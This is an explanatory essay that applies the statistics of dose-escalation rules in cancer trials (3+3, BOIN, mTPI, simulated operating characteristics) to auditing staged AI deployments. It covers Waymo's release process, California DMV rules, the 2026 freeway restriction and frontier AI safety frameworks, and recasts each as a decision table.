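# Auditing the rules that widen an AI deployment: decision tables and simulated averages

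## How drug trials decide when to raise the dose, and how such rules are judged

An escalation protocol is a rule for deciding whether to widen the deployment of an AI system, hold it at its present scale or step it back, based on the incidents so far. Doctors who give a new cancer drug to people for the first time follow the same kind of rule to decide when they may raise the dose, based on the harm they have observed. Statisticians have studied these medical rules for decades and judge them mainly by averages over thousands of simulated trials. Many of the rules also fit in a decision table, a small grid with one decision for every possible count of bad outcomes. Such a table could help people who must approve an AI rollout before it starts, though nearly all the evidence about how useful these tables are comes from medicine.

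### Phase I cancer trials

Investigators in a phase I cancer trial look for the highest dose of a drug that patients can tolerate. Participants are typically people for whom standard treatments have stopped working or do not exist. Oncologists have usually assumed that a larger dose works better against the tumour but also does more harm. Raising the dose too fast therefore exposes patients to excessive toxicity, while raising it too slowly leaves them on doses too weak to help. Rubinstein and Simon, in *Phase I Clinical Trial Design*, call this the fundamental conflict of such trials.

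Investigators usually fix an ascending list of doses in advance. Wheeler, Mander and colleagues (2019), in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*, cite a review of 197 trials that tested a median of five doses, with a range of two to twelve. The starting dose is based on animal studies and is usually a tenth of the dose that kills 10% of mice, scaled by body surface area, or less if dogs are more sensitive. In the traditional scheme, the second dose is double the first, the third is 67% above the second, and later increases shrink to 33%.

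At each dose the investigators treat a small group of patients, called a cohort, and watch for dose-limiting toxicities. These are side effects that the trial's protocol lists beforehand as severe enough to count against the dose, usually grade 3 or above on a five-grade scale on which grade 5 is death. The investigators typically watch for the first treatment cycle of 28 days, according to *Dose Optimization of Targeted Therapies for Oncologic Indications*, and then record whether each patient had a dose-limiting toxicity. However, Hather and Mackey (2008), in *Some notable properties of the standard oncology phase I design*, point out that doctors cannot always separate the effects of the drug from those of the cancer or of another medicine. Sometimes they recognise an outcome as dose-limiting only after several patients have had it, when the trial may already have moved to a higher dose.

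The target rate is the probability of toxicity that investigators will accept, and the maximum tolerated dose is, roughly, the dose whose true probability of toxicity is closest to that target. Wheeler and colleagues put the usual target between 20 and 35%, with some trials going as high as 40%. The target depends on the disease and on what other treatment the patients could have.

### The 3+3 rule, count by count

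The most common rule for moving between doses is the 3+3. Li, Zhou and Yan (2024), in *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, found it in about 74% of the dose-escalation trials they reviewed from 2020 to 2022. Investigators treat three patients at a dose, then decide what to do next based on how many have a dose-limiting toxicity. The result is written x/n, where x is the number of patients with a dose-limiting toxicity and n is the number treated at that dose.

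- At 0/3 they escalate, and the next three patients receive the next higher dose.
- At 1/3 they stay, and treat three more patients at the same dose.
- At 2/3 or 3/3 they rule the dose out for the rest of the trial and go down one level.
- At 1/6, when the second three patients have had no toxicity, they escalate after all.
- At 2/6 or more they rule the dose out and go down.

The trial ends when six patients have taken a dose, at most one of them has had a toxicity, and the investigators have ruled out the next higher dose. They then declare the lower dose the maximum tolerated dose.

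Hather and Mackey rearranged these instructions as a grid, with patients across the top and toxicities down the side. They took the layout from Ji, Li and Bekele, who introduced it in 2007 for their own design.

| Toxicities at this dose | 3 patients | 6 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | escalate | escalate |
| 1 | stay | escalate |
| 2 | rule out, de-escalate | rule out, de-escalate |
| 3 | rule out, de-escalate | rule out, de-escalate |
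| 4 | impossible | rule out, de-escalate |

So the oldest rule in common use is already a very small decision table. It has no rows for five or six toxicities because a trial cannot reach those totals. The trial stops testing a dose if two of the first three patients have toxicities, so the most it can record at one dose is four, with one in the first cohort and three in the second.

Nobody following the rule ever carries out the grid's "escalate" decision at 0/6. The trial moves to the next dose as soon as three patients show no toxicity, so a dose collects six such patients only when investigators return to it from a higher dose they have ruled out, or when no higher dose exists. In both cases the trial stops. The "escalate" at 1/6 does apply, but only while the next dose up is still open. To apply the table correctly, an investigator therefore needs to know both the count and whether the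 dose above is closed. Hather and Mackey state this exception, but it is easy to overlook in the grid.

Nor does the grid contain a target rate. The 3+3 never had one. Hather and Mackey report that investigators generally believe the rule finds a dose at which 17 to 33% of patients suffer a toxicity, but the rate it settles on depends on how steeply toxicity happens to rise from dose to dose. An investigator can still work out what the rule implies at a single dose. Suppose each patient there has the same probability p of a toxicity, independently of the others. The trial escalates either after 0/3 or after 1/3 followed by three patients without toxicity, so the probability of escalating is

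(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³.

With p = 0.30, the probability of raising the dose is 0.343 + 0.441 × 0.343, or about 0.494. Cui (2026), in *The Statistical Compass*, draws attention to this figure. If a dose harms three patients in ten, which many oncologists would place right at the limit, the rule still goes higher about half the time. Cui does not call this wrong in itself, but objects that nobody declared the trade-off before using the rule. Rubinstein and Simon tabulate the probability of halting, which rises slowly with the true rate of harm: 9% when the rate is 10%, 29% at 20%, 51% at 30%, 69% at 40% and 83% at 50%.

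Small changes in a decision table can matter a good deal. *A seamless dose-optimization design for monotherapy and combination therapy* (2026) reports the chances of each decision under a newer rule. With three patients and a true toxicity rate of 30%, they are 34.3% for escalating, 44.1% for staying and 21.6% for de-escalating. These are exactly the chances of seeing toxicity in 0/3, 1/3 and at least 2/3 patients, so the newer rule and the 3+3 agree at that point. With six patients, the chances are 42.0%, 32.4% and 25.6%, which fit a table that stays at the current dose after 2/6, where the 3+3 closes the dose.

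### Operating characteristics

The formula above covers one visit to one dose. A whole trial follows a path, which is one complete sequence of outcomes and decisions, and the number of possible paths grows quickly. Norris and Triska (2024), in *An Executable Specification of Oncology Dose-Escalation Protocols with Prolog*, wrote the 3+3 as a computer program and used it to list all 46 paths for a trial with only two doses. For longer trials and more complicated rules, statisticians usually run simulations.

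Statisticians test a rule by simulating trials. They assign each dose a true probability of toxicity and call the resulting list a scenario. For each simulated patient, a computer randomly draws whether a toxicity occurs, using the probability at that patient's dose. It applies the rule to the count of toxicities, moves to the dose the rule prescribes, and repeats these steps until the trial ends with a recommended dose. After thousands of runs, the statisticians compare the recommendations with the probabilities they assigned. The averages across these runs are the rule's operating characteristics. They usually include how often the trials pick each dose, how many patients receive each dose, how many have a toxicity, and how large the trial becomes.

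*GUIP1*, a paper on a software package for designing these trials, gives an example of a simulated drug with six doses, whose true toxicity rates are 0.3, 1.6, 4.7, 10.7, 19.6 and 30.5%. The target is 20%, so the fifth dose is the correct choice. In 1,000 simulated trials of 25 patients each, the rule under study chose the fifth dose 45.5% of the time. It chose the fourth in 26.4% of trials and the sixth, which is too toxic, in 24.6%. On average, 7.3 of the 25 patients, or 29%, received the sixth dose. Multiplying the average number of patients at each dose by its true toxicity rate gives about 4.5 toxicities per trial. Twenty-five yes-or-no outcomes spread over six doses don't provide much information, which helps explain why the rule chose the correct dose less than half the time.

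Designers weigh two of these figures against each other, which Ji and Yang (2017), in *On the Interval-Based Dose-Finding Designs*, call reliability and safety. Reliability is the share of simulated trials that select the true maximum tolerated dose, and safety is the average share of patients treated at or below that dose. More of one usually means less of the other, because investigators learn that a dose is too high by giving it to patients.

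All such numbers depend on the truth that designers assume, so they run many scenarios. *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials* uses a typical set-up of 15 scenarios with five doses each, cohorts of three, at most 30 patients per trial, and 10,000 simulated trials per scenario. Ji and Yang collected 2,447 scenarios that users of an online design tool had entered for their own purposes, and simulated 2,000 trials for each. Of the five designs they compared, the 3+3 was the worst at identifying the right dose. They had good reason to use other people's scenarios, since a short list chosen by a design's inventor can easily make that design look better than it is.

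Hather and Mackey avoid the choice by looking for the worst case. Suppose a doctor would consider a toxicity rate of v unacceptable. The 3+3 is most likely to recommend a dose with a rate of v or higher when every dose from some point upwards has a rate of exactly v and every lower dose is harmless. The probability then has a closed formula. If 25% is unacceptable, the 3+3 has at most a 57% chance of recommending a dose with a rate that high or higher.

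The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance on Bayesian trial methods makes evaluating operating characteristics before the trial one of three core expectations, according to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026). This makes sense because, without simulation, a sponsor would have little idea how often a complicated rule goes wrong.

### Many trials and one trial

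A dose-finding rule can do well on average across simulated trials and still do badly in some of them, which matters because the investigator and patients go through only one trial. Oron and Hoff (2012), in *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*, measured this variation for the continual reassessment method, a design that refits a curve of toxicity against dose after each cohort and gives the next cohort the dose that the curve indicates is best. They simulated 1,000 trials, each with six doses and 16 cohorts of two patients. In one scenario, an average of about 8.5 of the 15 cohorts after the first received the right dose, and the most common result was 11. But in 14% of the trials, two cohorts or fewer received the right dose, which is fewer than if patients had been spread evenly over all six doses.

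Oron and Hoff then kept the same 32 simulated patients and shuffled only the order in which they arrived. The results varied almost as much as before, so a trial's outcome depended more on the chance order of arrival than on which patients happened to enroll. A much simpler rule, which raised the dose after a cohort with no toxicities and lowered it after any other, found the maximum tolerated dose about as often and varied far less from one trial to the next.

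Printing the full spread of results beside the average would solve part of this problem, but it would not tell a doctor who has just seen one toxicity in three patients what to do next. In Cui's example of the 3+3 rule, one of the first three patients at a dose has a toxicity, so three more receive the same dose. If none of those three has a toxicity, the next cohort gets a higher dose, and if one does, the next cohort gets a lower one. The seventh patient's dose therefore depends on a single patient's outcome, and a decision table shows this before anyone enrols. For this reason, Ji and Yang propose that investigators review decision tables beside the simulated averages. They recommend interval designs, newer rules that compare the evidence at a dose with a range around the target toxicity rate, partly because these also produce a fixed table.

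### From doses to deployment stages

A developer who releases an AI system gradually faces a similar problem. A stage, meaning one level of the deployment's scale or autonomy, corresponds to a dose, and a batch of exposure units, such as reviewed sessions or miles driven, corresponds to a cohort of patients. An event is an incident serious enough to count against the deployment, and it corresponds to a dose-limiting toxicity. After each batch, the developer advances, holds or steps back. One event in 300 reviewed sessions goes in the cell 1/300, just as one toxicity in three patients goes in 1/3. Cui applies the same probability model to toxicities within a dose cohort and to incidents in a comparable stream of users, requests or releases, and warns that time trends, learning effects and changing protocols can invalidate it. The shared model justifies the arithmetic, but it is not evidence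 that a rule from oncology would work well for software. Oncologists also assume that a higher dose is more toxic for each patient. Wider permissions may well make each session of an AI system riskier, but admitting more users of the same kind mostly adds sessions rather than making each one riskier.

In customer support and in much discussion of human oversight, "escalation" means handing a single case to a person, as when an AI agent stops and asks an employee to approve a payment. An escalation protocol borrowed from drug trials instead governs the deployment as a whole. A developer could widen a deployment in which the system hands over every tenth case, or shrink one in which it hands over none. The developer decides beforehand whether a handover counts as an event.

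The trials and simulations described above all concern drugs, so the comparison with AI rests on argument and on the arithmetic of counts. Anyone who has to approve a staged rollout still faces two questions. The first is whether a developer's plan can be written as a decision table at all, since its stages, events and exposure units are much less settled than doses, toxicities and patients. The second is whether such a table, if it can be written, would show behaviour in single cases that averages over thousands of simulated rollouts would hide.

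## Writing an AI deployment protocol as a rule over counts

Developers and regulators usually write escalation protocols for AI in prose. To turn one into a decision table, an auditor first has to make six choices, about the stages, the exposure unit, the event, the observation window, the permitted decisions and the data behind them. The auditor then enters the decision that the text gives for each possible count, leaving the cell blank if it gives none. Several protocols are public, and they differ a lot in how much of the table they fill.

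### From prose to a grid

A deployment can grow in several directions at once, unlike a drug trial, which has one ascending list of doses. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, approves new versions of its driving software. Managers choose the conditions in which the cars may drive, how fast the new version spreads through the fleet, the maximum mileage, and how much of that mileage each city gets. An auditor can keep the table small by arranging such settings as a single ladder of stages, but somebody must then decide whether freeways in one city are a bigger step than ordinary streets in five. Giving every combination its own stage avoids that question, but three road types, four cities and three fleet sizes make 36 combinations, most of which would gather little data. A ladder on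 which each stage changes one thing is usually better, because if events follow, that change is the obvious one to investigate.

The exposure unit should be whatever gives an event its chance to happen. Waymo measures collisions per million miles, but for some traffic rules it uses either events per mile or the success rate per encounter. Suppose a car drives 100,000 miles, meets 40 construction closures and wrongly enters two of them. Its error rate is 2 per 100,000 miles or 2 per 40 closures, and only the second figure makes the problem obvious. Miles are easier to count, however, and harder to argue about. To count closures, the developer must identify every one the car met, including those the car failed to notice. The choice of unit also matters for an AI agent that handles payments, because counting sessions gives a session with one payment the same weight as a session with 400.

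The next choice is which events to count. If only injuries count, few people will dispute the total, but the first warning may come only after someone is hurt. Counting broken rules or near misses gives earlier warning, but leaves more room for dispute. A third option is to count events by their potential harm. Waymo grades software bugs by the worst harm they could plausibly cause, and an auditor could grade incidents the same way, so that a car driving through a closed lane counts as serious even if nobody was there.

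Someone also has to decide whether an event has occurred. The developer has the best access to the records but also the strongest interest in a low count. For driverless cars, California has given part of this job to the police. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the new rules, explains that since July 2026 an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a formal notice. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it urgent.

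The observation window is how long the developer waits for events before making a decision. Investigators in a drug trial typically wait 28 days. The window should cover the same period for events and exposure, but the two periods can differ under California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the regulation that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) applies to driverless services. An applicant reports all its test miles in the intended driving conditions but only the collisions of the past year. If a company tested at a steady pace for two years, drove 100,000 miles and had four collisions each year, dividing the collisions it must report by its total mileage would give half the true rate. The DMV could correct this if an auditor noticed the mismatch and the DMV knew when the company drove the miles.

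Advance, hold and step back cover most decisions, though the protocol should specify how far back a step goes. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) mentions limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather, any of which would count as a step back. The protocol should also specify whether a stage can reopen. Under the 3+3 design, a dose that proves too toxic stays closed because the drug remains the same, whereas a developer can repair software and try the stage again.

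That possibility complicates the last choice, which is what data to use in the rule. Waymo combines tests of the new version, road data from earlier versions that it still considers relevant, and simulated collisions. More data make the estimate steadier, but someone must judge which old miles still apply. A developer can erase a bad record with a trivial patch if the count restarts at 0/0 after every update, but if it never restarts, a fault that engineers fixed a year ago counts forever. A reasonable compromise is to keep the old events unless the developer can show that the update removed their cause.

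Once the auditor has settled all this, filling in the grid mostly takes careful reading. Suppose a developer's protocol commits it to expanding access "if serious incidents remain rare". Almost every cell for more than zero events is blank, because the protocol doesn't define "serious" or set a number for "rare". A more precise protocol might require the developer to advance after 300 reviewed sessions with no event, hold at one event and step back at two or more. This fills the whole column for 300 sessions. But unless the protocol also covers earlier counts, the cell for two events in 50 sessions is blank, and a developer in that position could argue for continuing to 300 before doing anything.

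### Software releases and hospital wards

Software engineers already use rules that come close to a full table. One is the error budget, which Google's reliability engineers popularised. A team sets a reliability target, and its budget is the number of failures the target permits. If 99.9% of requests must succeed, the budget is 1,000 failures per million requests. Under a common version of the rule, the team stops releasing new features when failures exceed the budget, in this case at the 1,001st failure. The event counted is a failed request, which a computer can usually recognise, and the decision depends only on the count. The cells for stepping back remain blank unless the team adds a rule for them.

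In a canary release, engineers send a small share of users to the new version, compare its error rate with the old version's, and return everyone to the old version if the new one does worse. This rule depends on two counts, one for each version, so it doesn't fit a grid with only x and n. An auditor can print a separate grid for each plausible error rate of the old version, or fix that rate in advance. AI developers can use both methods for failures that a computer can detect, such as a crashed session. Often a person has to recognise a harmful answer or an unauthorised payment, so counts of these failures arrive more slowly and are easier to dispute.

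Medical researchers have also proposed introducing AI tools into hospitals in phases modelled on those of clinical trials. A hospital might first run a tool in the background without showing its output to staff, then let a few wards use it under supervision, and then extend it to the rest. These phases could be the stages of a decision table, but the hospital would still have to fill in the cells. For a tool that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, it would have to decide whether to count missed patients or false alarms, and whether to count them per patient, per alert or per day on the ward. It would also have to write down how many missed cases among the first 200 patients would keep the tool in the background. Without that number, the plan has no fixed rule for when to move to the next phase.

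### Driverless cars in California

Driverless cars have the most detailed public protocols of any AI system that can injure people, at least in California. The state regulates their growth through permits, and Waymo has described its own approval process at length.

Favarò and colleagues, who work for Waymo, list twelve criteria that the company applies before it releases a new version. Some concern performance, such as predicted collision rates, obedience to traffic rules, and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. Others concern process, such as whether engineers have finished their safety analyses. Several would suit a decision table well. For example, Waymo compares predicted collisions per million miles at each level of severity with an adjusted rate for human drivers.

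But the paper contains no targets. Its criterion on high-severity risks has an "X" where a percentage would go. The paper explains that industry and regulators will have to agree on minimum benchmarks, which they can do only after discussing more precisely which measurements to combine. Waymo does set its targets internally before each evaluation. A threshold missing from the paper may therefore exist inside the company, so an outsider can't conclude that Waymo never chose one.

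The twelve targets would also not be enough to decide a release by themselves. The specialists responsible for each method report to a steering committee of senior managers, which makes a recommendation to a safety board, and the board decides. Favarò and colleagues write that no single criterion is enough to show that a release is safe, and that a single failing indicator seldom shows that it is unsafe. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, a shorter account of the same process, adds that the industry has not agreed on how a company should establish that its cars are ready.

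Favarò and colleagues also argue that companies can use both aggregate statistics and judgements about single events, and should. An aggregate figure, such as injuries per million miles, covers the whole service but can hide dangerous behaviour in one uncommon situation. Examining how a car behaved in that situation can expose the problem but cannot show how often it causes harm. A footnote mentions that single events have already blocked whole deployments and restricted active ones. This is a difficulty for any table based only on totals, because one event in a million miles might lead Waymo to stop a deployment or to carry on, depending on what happened. An auditor can partly solve this by keeping a separate table for each class of event, so that a scraped bumper and a car in a work zone are never counted in the same cell.

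California publishes more numbers than Waymo does. A manufacturer moves from testing with a safety driver to testing without one and then to full deployment. It must drive at least 50,000 test miles in each testing phase for an ordinary car, or 500,000 for a heavy truck. A company that already has a permit must apply again before it makes certain changes, and for an ordinary car it must first drive another 25,000 test miles. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, counts seven such changes, including a new level of automation and new days of operation. Under the rules as written, the minimum mileage for adding Sunday service is the same as for adding freeways.

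Extracted as a rule, the requirements for an ordinary car look like this.

| Situation | Decision | Number in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50,000 test miles in the current phase | hold | 50,000 miles |
| 50,000 test miles or more | advance if the DMV finds no unreasonable risk | no event count |
| Permit holder wants a new road type, area or timetable | advance after more testing and DMV approval | 25,000 miles, no event count |
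| Imminent hazard | DMV may step the service back at once | none |
| Restriction in force | advance again when the DMV is satisfied with the repair | none |

California therefore specifies how many miles a company must test, but its approval provision doesn't specify how many collisions in 50,000 miles would be too many. Applicants must report collisions, hard braking and immobilised vehicles, and submit a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe. The DMV then decides whether the company's testing shows that the risk is not unreasonable. Completing the required miles cannot by itself settle this, since Sidley cites research suggesting that driverless cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate their safety using injury and death counts alone.

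The last row of the table may matter most to a company in trouble. A permit holder must complete the extra 25,000 test miles before it first gets permission for freeways. To regain that permission after a restriction, it must submit data showing how it has fixed the problem, but the regulation sets no minimum mileage. The DMV can demand as much evidence as it likes. An auditor would still want to know why the regulation sets a fixed minimum only for first entry.

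### The freeway restriction of November 2026

In November 2026 the DMV used its power to step a deployment back when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had paused its freeway rides in May because of problems with construction zones. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones, and it resumed the rides later in the year. On November 5 three of its cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV's restriction took effect on November 11. It covered only California, but Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, and kept operating on city streets.

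*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that the incidents at the construction site involved no injuries or collisions. According to Potter, Waymo's driverless cars have also had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. Was the DMV wrong to step Waymo back?

The answer depends first on what counts as an event. If only collisions and injuries count, the Route 101 incident adds zero. If each affected closure counts once, it adds one. If each car counts, it adds three, and the car on Interstate 280 brings the two-day total to four. A rule with a limit of two would therefore hold or step back under some definitions and carry on under others. The auditor would also need a denominator, preferably the number of closures that Waymo's cars had met and handled correctly.

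California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of the companion rules, defines an imminent hazard as a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue until an investigation is complete. The DMV can therefore find a hazard before anyone is injured. It has to forecast the risk, and the past injury rate is only one piece of evidence for that forecast. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesman said the cars had repeatedly entered zones where construction workers were present, even after restrictions and corrections that followed similar incidents on May 18. The repetition clearly mattered to the decision, but a table cell with only the latest count would omit it.

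A good overall safety record also doesn't show that every stage of a deployment is safe. Suppose that 5% of a company's miles are on freeways, where its cars have twice as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers, and that on city streets they have 92% fewer. If human drivers have the same injury-crash rate on both kinds of road, the company's combined rate is 0.95 × 0.08 + 0.05 × 2, or about 0.18 of the human rate, an overall reduction of 82%. These figures are invented, and Waymo's freeway crash record may well be better than that of human drivers.

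The rule that governs a deployment has operating characteristics of its own, separate from the safety of the cars. Take an invented rule that steps a company back if its cars wrongly enter at least two of 100 closures. If each entry is an independent accident with probability p, the chance of a step back is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ − 100p(1 − p)⁹⁹.

The rule restricts a company whose cars enter 1% of closures about 26% of the time, and one whose cars enter 5% about 96% of the time. If 1% is acceptable, the rule needlessly restricts about a quarter of the acceptable companies, and if 5% is dangerous, it misses 4% of the dangerous ones. An excellent injury record on city streets would change neither figure. A real calculation would have to allow for clusters, because three cars entering the same closure are hardly independent events.

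We therefore cannot judge California's rule for restricting driverless cars by Waymo's average safety. A weak rule can look excellent for years if the company it governs is careful, and even a good rule will sometimes restrict a company unnecessarily. The November decision is a single case, so we can learn little from it about how often the DMV's approach leads to mistakes. But a company with an excellent average could not have predicted the decision from the published numbers, because the rules do not specify how many incursions trigger a restriction.

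### Frontier safety frameworks

Developers of the most capable AI models have another kind of protocol, the frontier safety framework, which sets out when a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. These frameworks are based mainly on what a model can do in tests, rather than how many incidents it has caused among users. An auditor can still treat the test results as counts, with each attempt at a dangerous task as the exposure unit and each success as an event. But the tasks are not a random sample of what users will ask for, so three successes in ten attempts does not mean that three in ten user sessions would end in harm.

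The original idea was a conditional rule. A company would declare it unsafe to train a model with certain capabilities unless certain protections were in place, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose writer worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Such a rule is easy to write as a decision table if somebody specifies which test results establish the capability.

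Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, has chapters on recommendations for the industry, a roadmap for safety work, risk reports and governance, and it provides for external review of the reports. An auditor would have to look in the risk reports for the results and the reasoning that links them to a decision. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research group on AI governance, welcomes the roadmap and reports as a gain in transparency but finds that they still rely largely on the company's own reporting. In a decision table, this would give the developer considerable influence over what counts as an event.

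Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has named thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open new ones. A model that reaches High must have safeguards, so the threshold leads to a decision. But an outsider cannot reconstruct how many successes in a test put a model over the threshold. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, the framework does not detail the tests, and OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capability.

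OpenAI soon had to apply the upper threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced on August 7 that, based on recent test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. The wording "cannot rule out" is useful to an auditor because it means that an uncertain result leads to the stricter treatment. Under a rule that required proof of the capability, the same results could have left the model in the lower category. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that eleven days later, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework now that its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

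Google DeepMind introduced comparable thresholds, called critical capability levels, in 2024. An auditor would also ask which result, in how many attempts, puts a model at one of these levels.

Some of the missing numbers may be in system cards, the documents that developers publish about the testing of new models. Suppose one reports that a model completed three of ten simulated attacks, and that two of 16 employees thought it could replace a junior researcher. Both results look like cells, 3/10 and 2/16. The auditor should check whether the company stated what it would have done at 5/10 or 6/16. If it didn't, the reader can't tell whether any other result would have led to a different decision. Employees of one company also talk to each other, so the 16 survey answers may contain much less information than 16 independent tests.

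### Blank cells and judgement

Waymo's researchers would probably object to much of this. They argue that nobody can yet combine all the risks of a system as complicated as a driverless car into a single number, so people have to weigh the twelve criteria together. They have a point. A new kind of failure may deserve a halt the first time it appears, and a fixed limit of three events might encourage a company to wait for two more before acting. A company could also keep its count below the limit by describing serious incidents as minor.

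An auditor can still make the table. If the decision at 1/300 belongs to a committee, the auditor writes "committee" in the cell. This is already a finding, because it shows the people who must approve the rollout how much of the protocol depends on judgements that nobody has made yet. The developer may also have intended to leave the decision open. GovAI prefers a company to be honest about its constraints rather than keep commitments it won't follow in practice. For the same reason, an openly blank cell is better than an invented threshold that managers will ignore under pressure.

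A developer can leave a decision to judgement and still write rules that constrain it. The protocol can name the people who decide, set them a deadline, and specify what happens to the deployment in the meantime. It can also set the outcome in extreme cases, for instance by requiring a step back at three events and leaving the committee to decide only when there are one or two. Waymo names the bodies that decide on a release but not the results that would make them refuse it.

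In California, whether a DMV restriction applies during a dispute depends on how urgent the case is. If the DMV finds an imminent hazard, the restriction applies at once and stays in force while the company waits for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request. In less urgent cases, the DMV must usually give 30 days' notice. If the company requests a hearing in time and the DMV has not reached a decision by the end of the notice period, the DMV must postpone the order, so the cars keep driving in the meantime.

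## Computing the decision for every count

Most of the blank cells in these AI protocols are counts for which nobody has written down a decision. Statisticians avoid this problem in drug trials by using interval designs, which fill every cell by formula. The investigators choose a target rate and an interval around it before the trial starts, and anyone can then work out the whole table.

The formulas use only the number of events, x, and the number of exposure units, n, at the current stage. Results at other doses and the order of the toxicities don't affect the decision, so the same table applies to every dose, except that investigators can't go below the lowest dose or above the highest. A table for up to 12 patients has 90 cells.

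Ji, Liu and colleagues (2010), in *A modified toxicity probability interval method for dose-finding trials*, suggest setting the interval by asking the doctor for the lowest toxicity rate at which they would go on treating patients without raising the dose, and the highest at which they would go on without lowering it. Answers of 25% and 35% give an interval of 0.25 to 0.35 around a target of 30%. A developer could ask whoever approves a rollout the same questions, although the rates would usually be far lower.

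### BOIN

The Bayesian optimal interval design, or BOIN, is the easiest to apply. Investigators divide x by n and compare the result with two fixed boundaries. They escalate if x/n is at or below the lower boundary λe, de-escalate if it is at or above the upper boundary λd, and otherwise stay.

Yuan, Hess and colleagues (2016), in *Bayesian Optimal Interval Design*, derive the boundaries from the target rate φ and two other rates, φ1 and φ2. The highest rate that still calls for a larger dose is φ1, which defaults to 0.6 times the target. The lowest rate that calls for a smaller dose is φ2, which defaults to 1.4 times the target.

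If the true rate is p, the probability of a particular sequence with x toxicities among n patients is pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ. BOIN escalates when φ1 explains the results at least as well as φ does. The two explain them equally well when

φ1ˣ(1 − φ1)ⁿ⁻ˣ = φˣ(1 − φ)ⁿ⁻ˣ.

Taking logarithms and solving for x/n gives the lower boundary, and the same comparison between φ and φ2 gives the upper one:

λe = log[(1 − φ1)/(1 − φ)] ÷ log[φ(1 − φ1)/(φ1(1 − φ))]

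λd = log[(1 − φ)/(1 − φ2)] ÷ log[φ2(1 − φ)/(φ(1 − φ2))].

The number of patients cancels out, so the same boundaries apply from the first patient to the last. With a 30% target and default settings, φ1 is 0.18 and φ2 is 0.42:

λe = log(0.82/0.70) ÷ log(0.246/0.126) = 0.1582 ÷ 0.6690 = 0.2365

λd = log(0.70/0.58) ÷ log(0.294/0.174) = 0.1881 ÷ 0.5245 = 0.3585.

Yuan and colleagues print these as 0.236 and 0.358. Investigators therefore escalate at 0/3, stay at 1/3 and de-escalate at 2/3, as under the 3+3. Unlike the 3+3, BOIN also covers the case where two of six patients drop out and leave four usable results. Investigators then escalate at 0/4, stay at 1/4 and de-escalate at 2/4 or more. With five patients the table has no "stay" decision, so one patient's result can change the decision from escalate at 1/5 to de-escalate at 2/5.

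"Optimal" in the name means only that the boundaries minimise the chance of a wrong decision if the true rate is φ1, φ or φ2, each with a probability of one third. Ji (2020), in *Detangle Modern Dose-Finding Designs*, asks whether anyone believes that a toxicity rate can take only three values. Yuan and colleagues had already explained that the three rates mark the cases they most want to get right, much as a statistician planning a trial picks one effect size to calculate how many patients to enrol. That seems a fair answer, provided the people approving the rule know which three rates it uses.

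Two of BOIN's developers applied to the US Food and Drug Administration in March 2020, according to the FDA's *Statistical Review and Evaluation*. Lu's *Should the Choice of BOIN Design Parameter p.tox...* (2024) reports that the agency concluded in December 2021 that the design is fit for finding a maximum tolerated dose if toxicity rises with dose. The stages of an AI deployment may not meet that condition.

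The same arithmetic works for any target. If a developer accepts events in 1% of reviewed sessions and keeps the default settings, the boundaries are 0.78% and 1.19%. After 300 sessions, the developer would advance with up to two events, hold at three, and step back at four or more.

### mTPI

The modified toxicity probability interval design (mTPI) uses the number of patients as well as the observed toxicity rate. It starts from a uniform prior, which treats every toxicity rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After x toxicities among n patients, the updated distribution of the rate is the beta distribution Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1), which peaks at x/n and narrows as n grows.

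The interval 0.25 to 0.35 divides the scale into three parts: too low, acceptable and too toxic. For each part, the investigators calculate the unit probability mass, which is the probability that the true rate lies in that part, divided by the part's length. This is the average height of the beta curve over that part. They escalate if the lowest part has the largest unit probability mass, stay if the middle part does, and de-escalate if the highest part does.

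For the cell 3/6, the distribution is Beta(4, 4). The probability that the rate is below c equals the probability of at least four successes in seven independent attempts, each with success probability c. This is 0.071 for c = 0.25 and 0.200 for c = 0.35, and the remaining steps use only subtraction and division.

| True toxicity rate | Probability | Length | Unit probability mass |
|---|---|---|---|
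| below 0.25 | 0.071 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.129 | 0.10 | 1.29 |
| above 0.35 | 0.800 | 0.65 | 1.23 |

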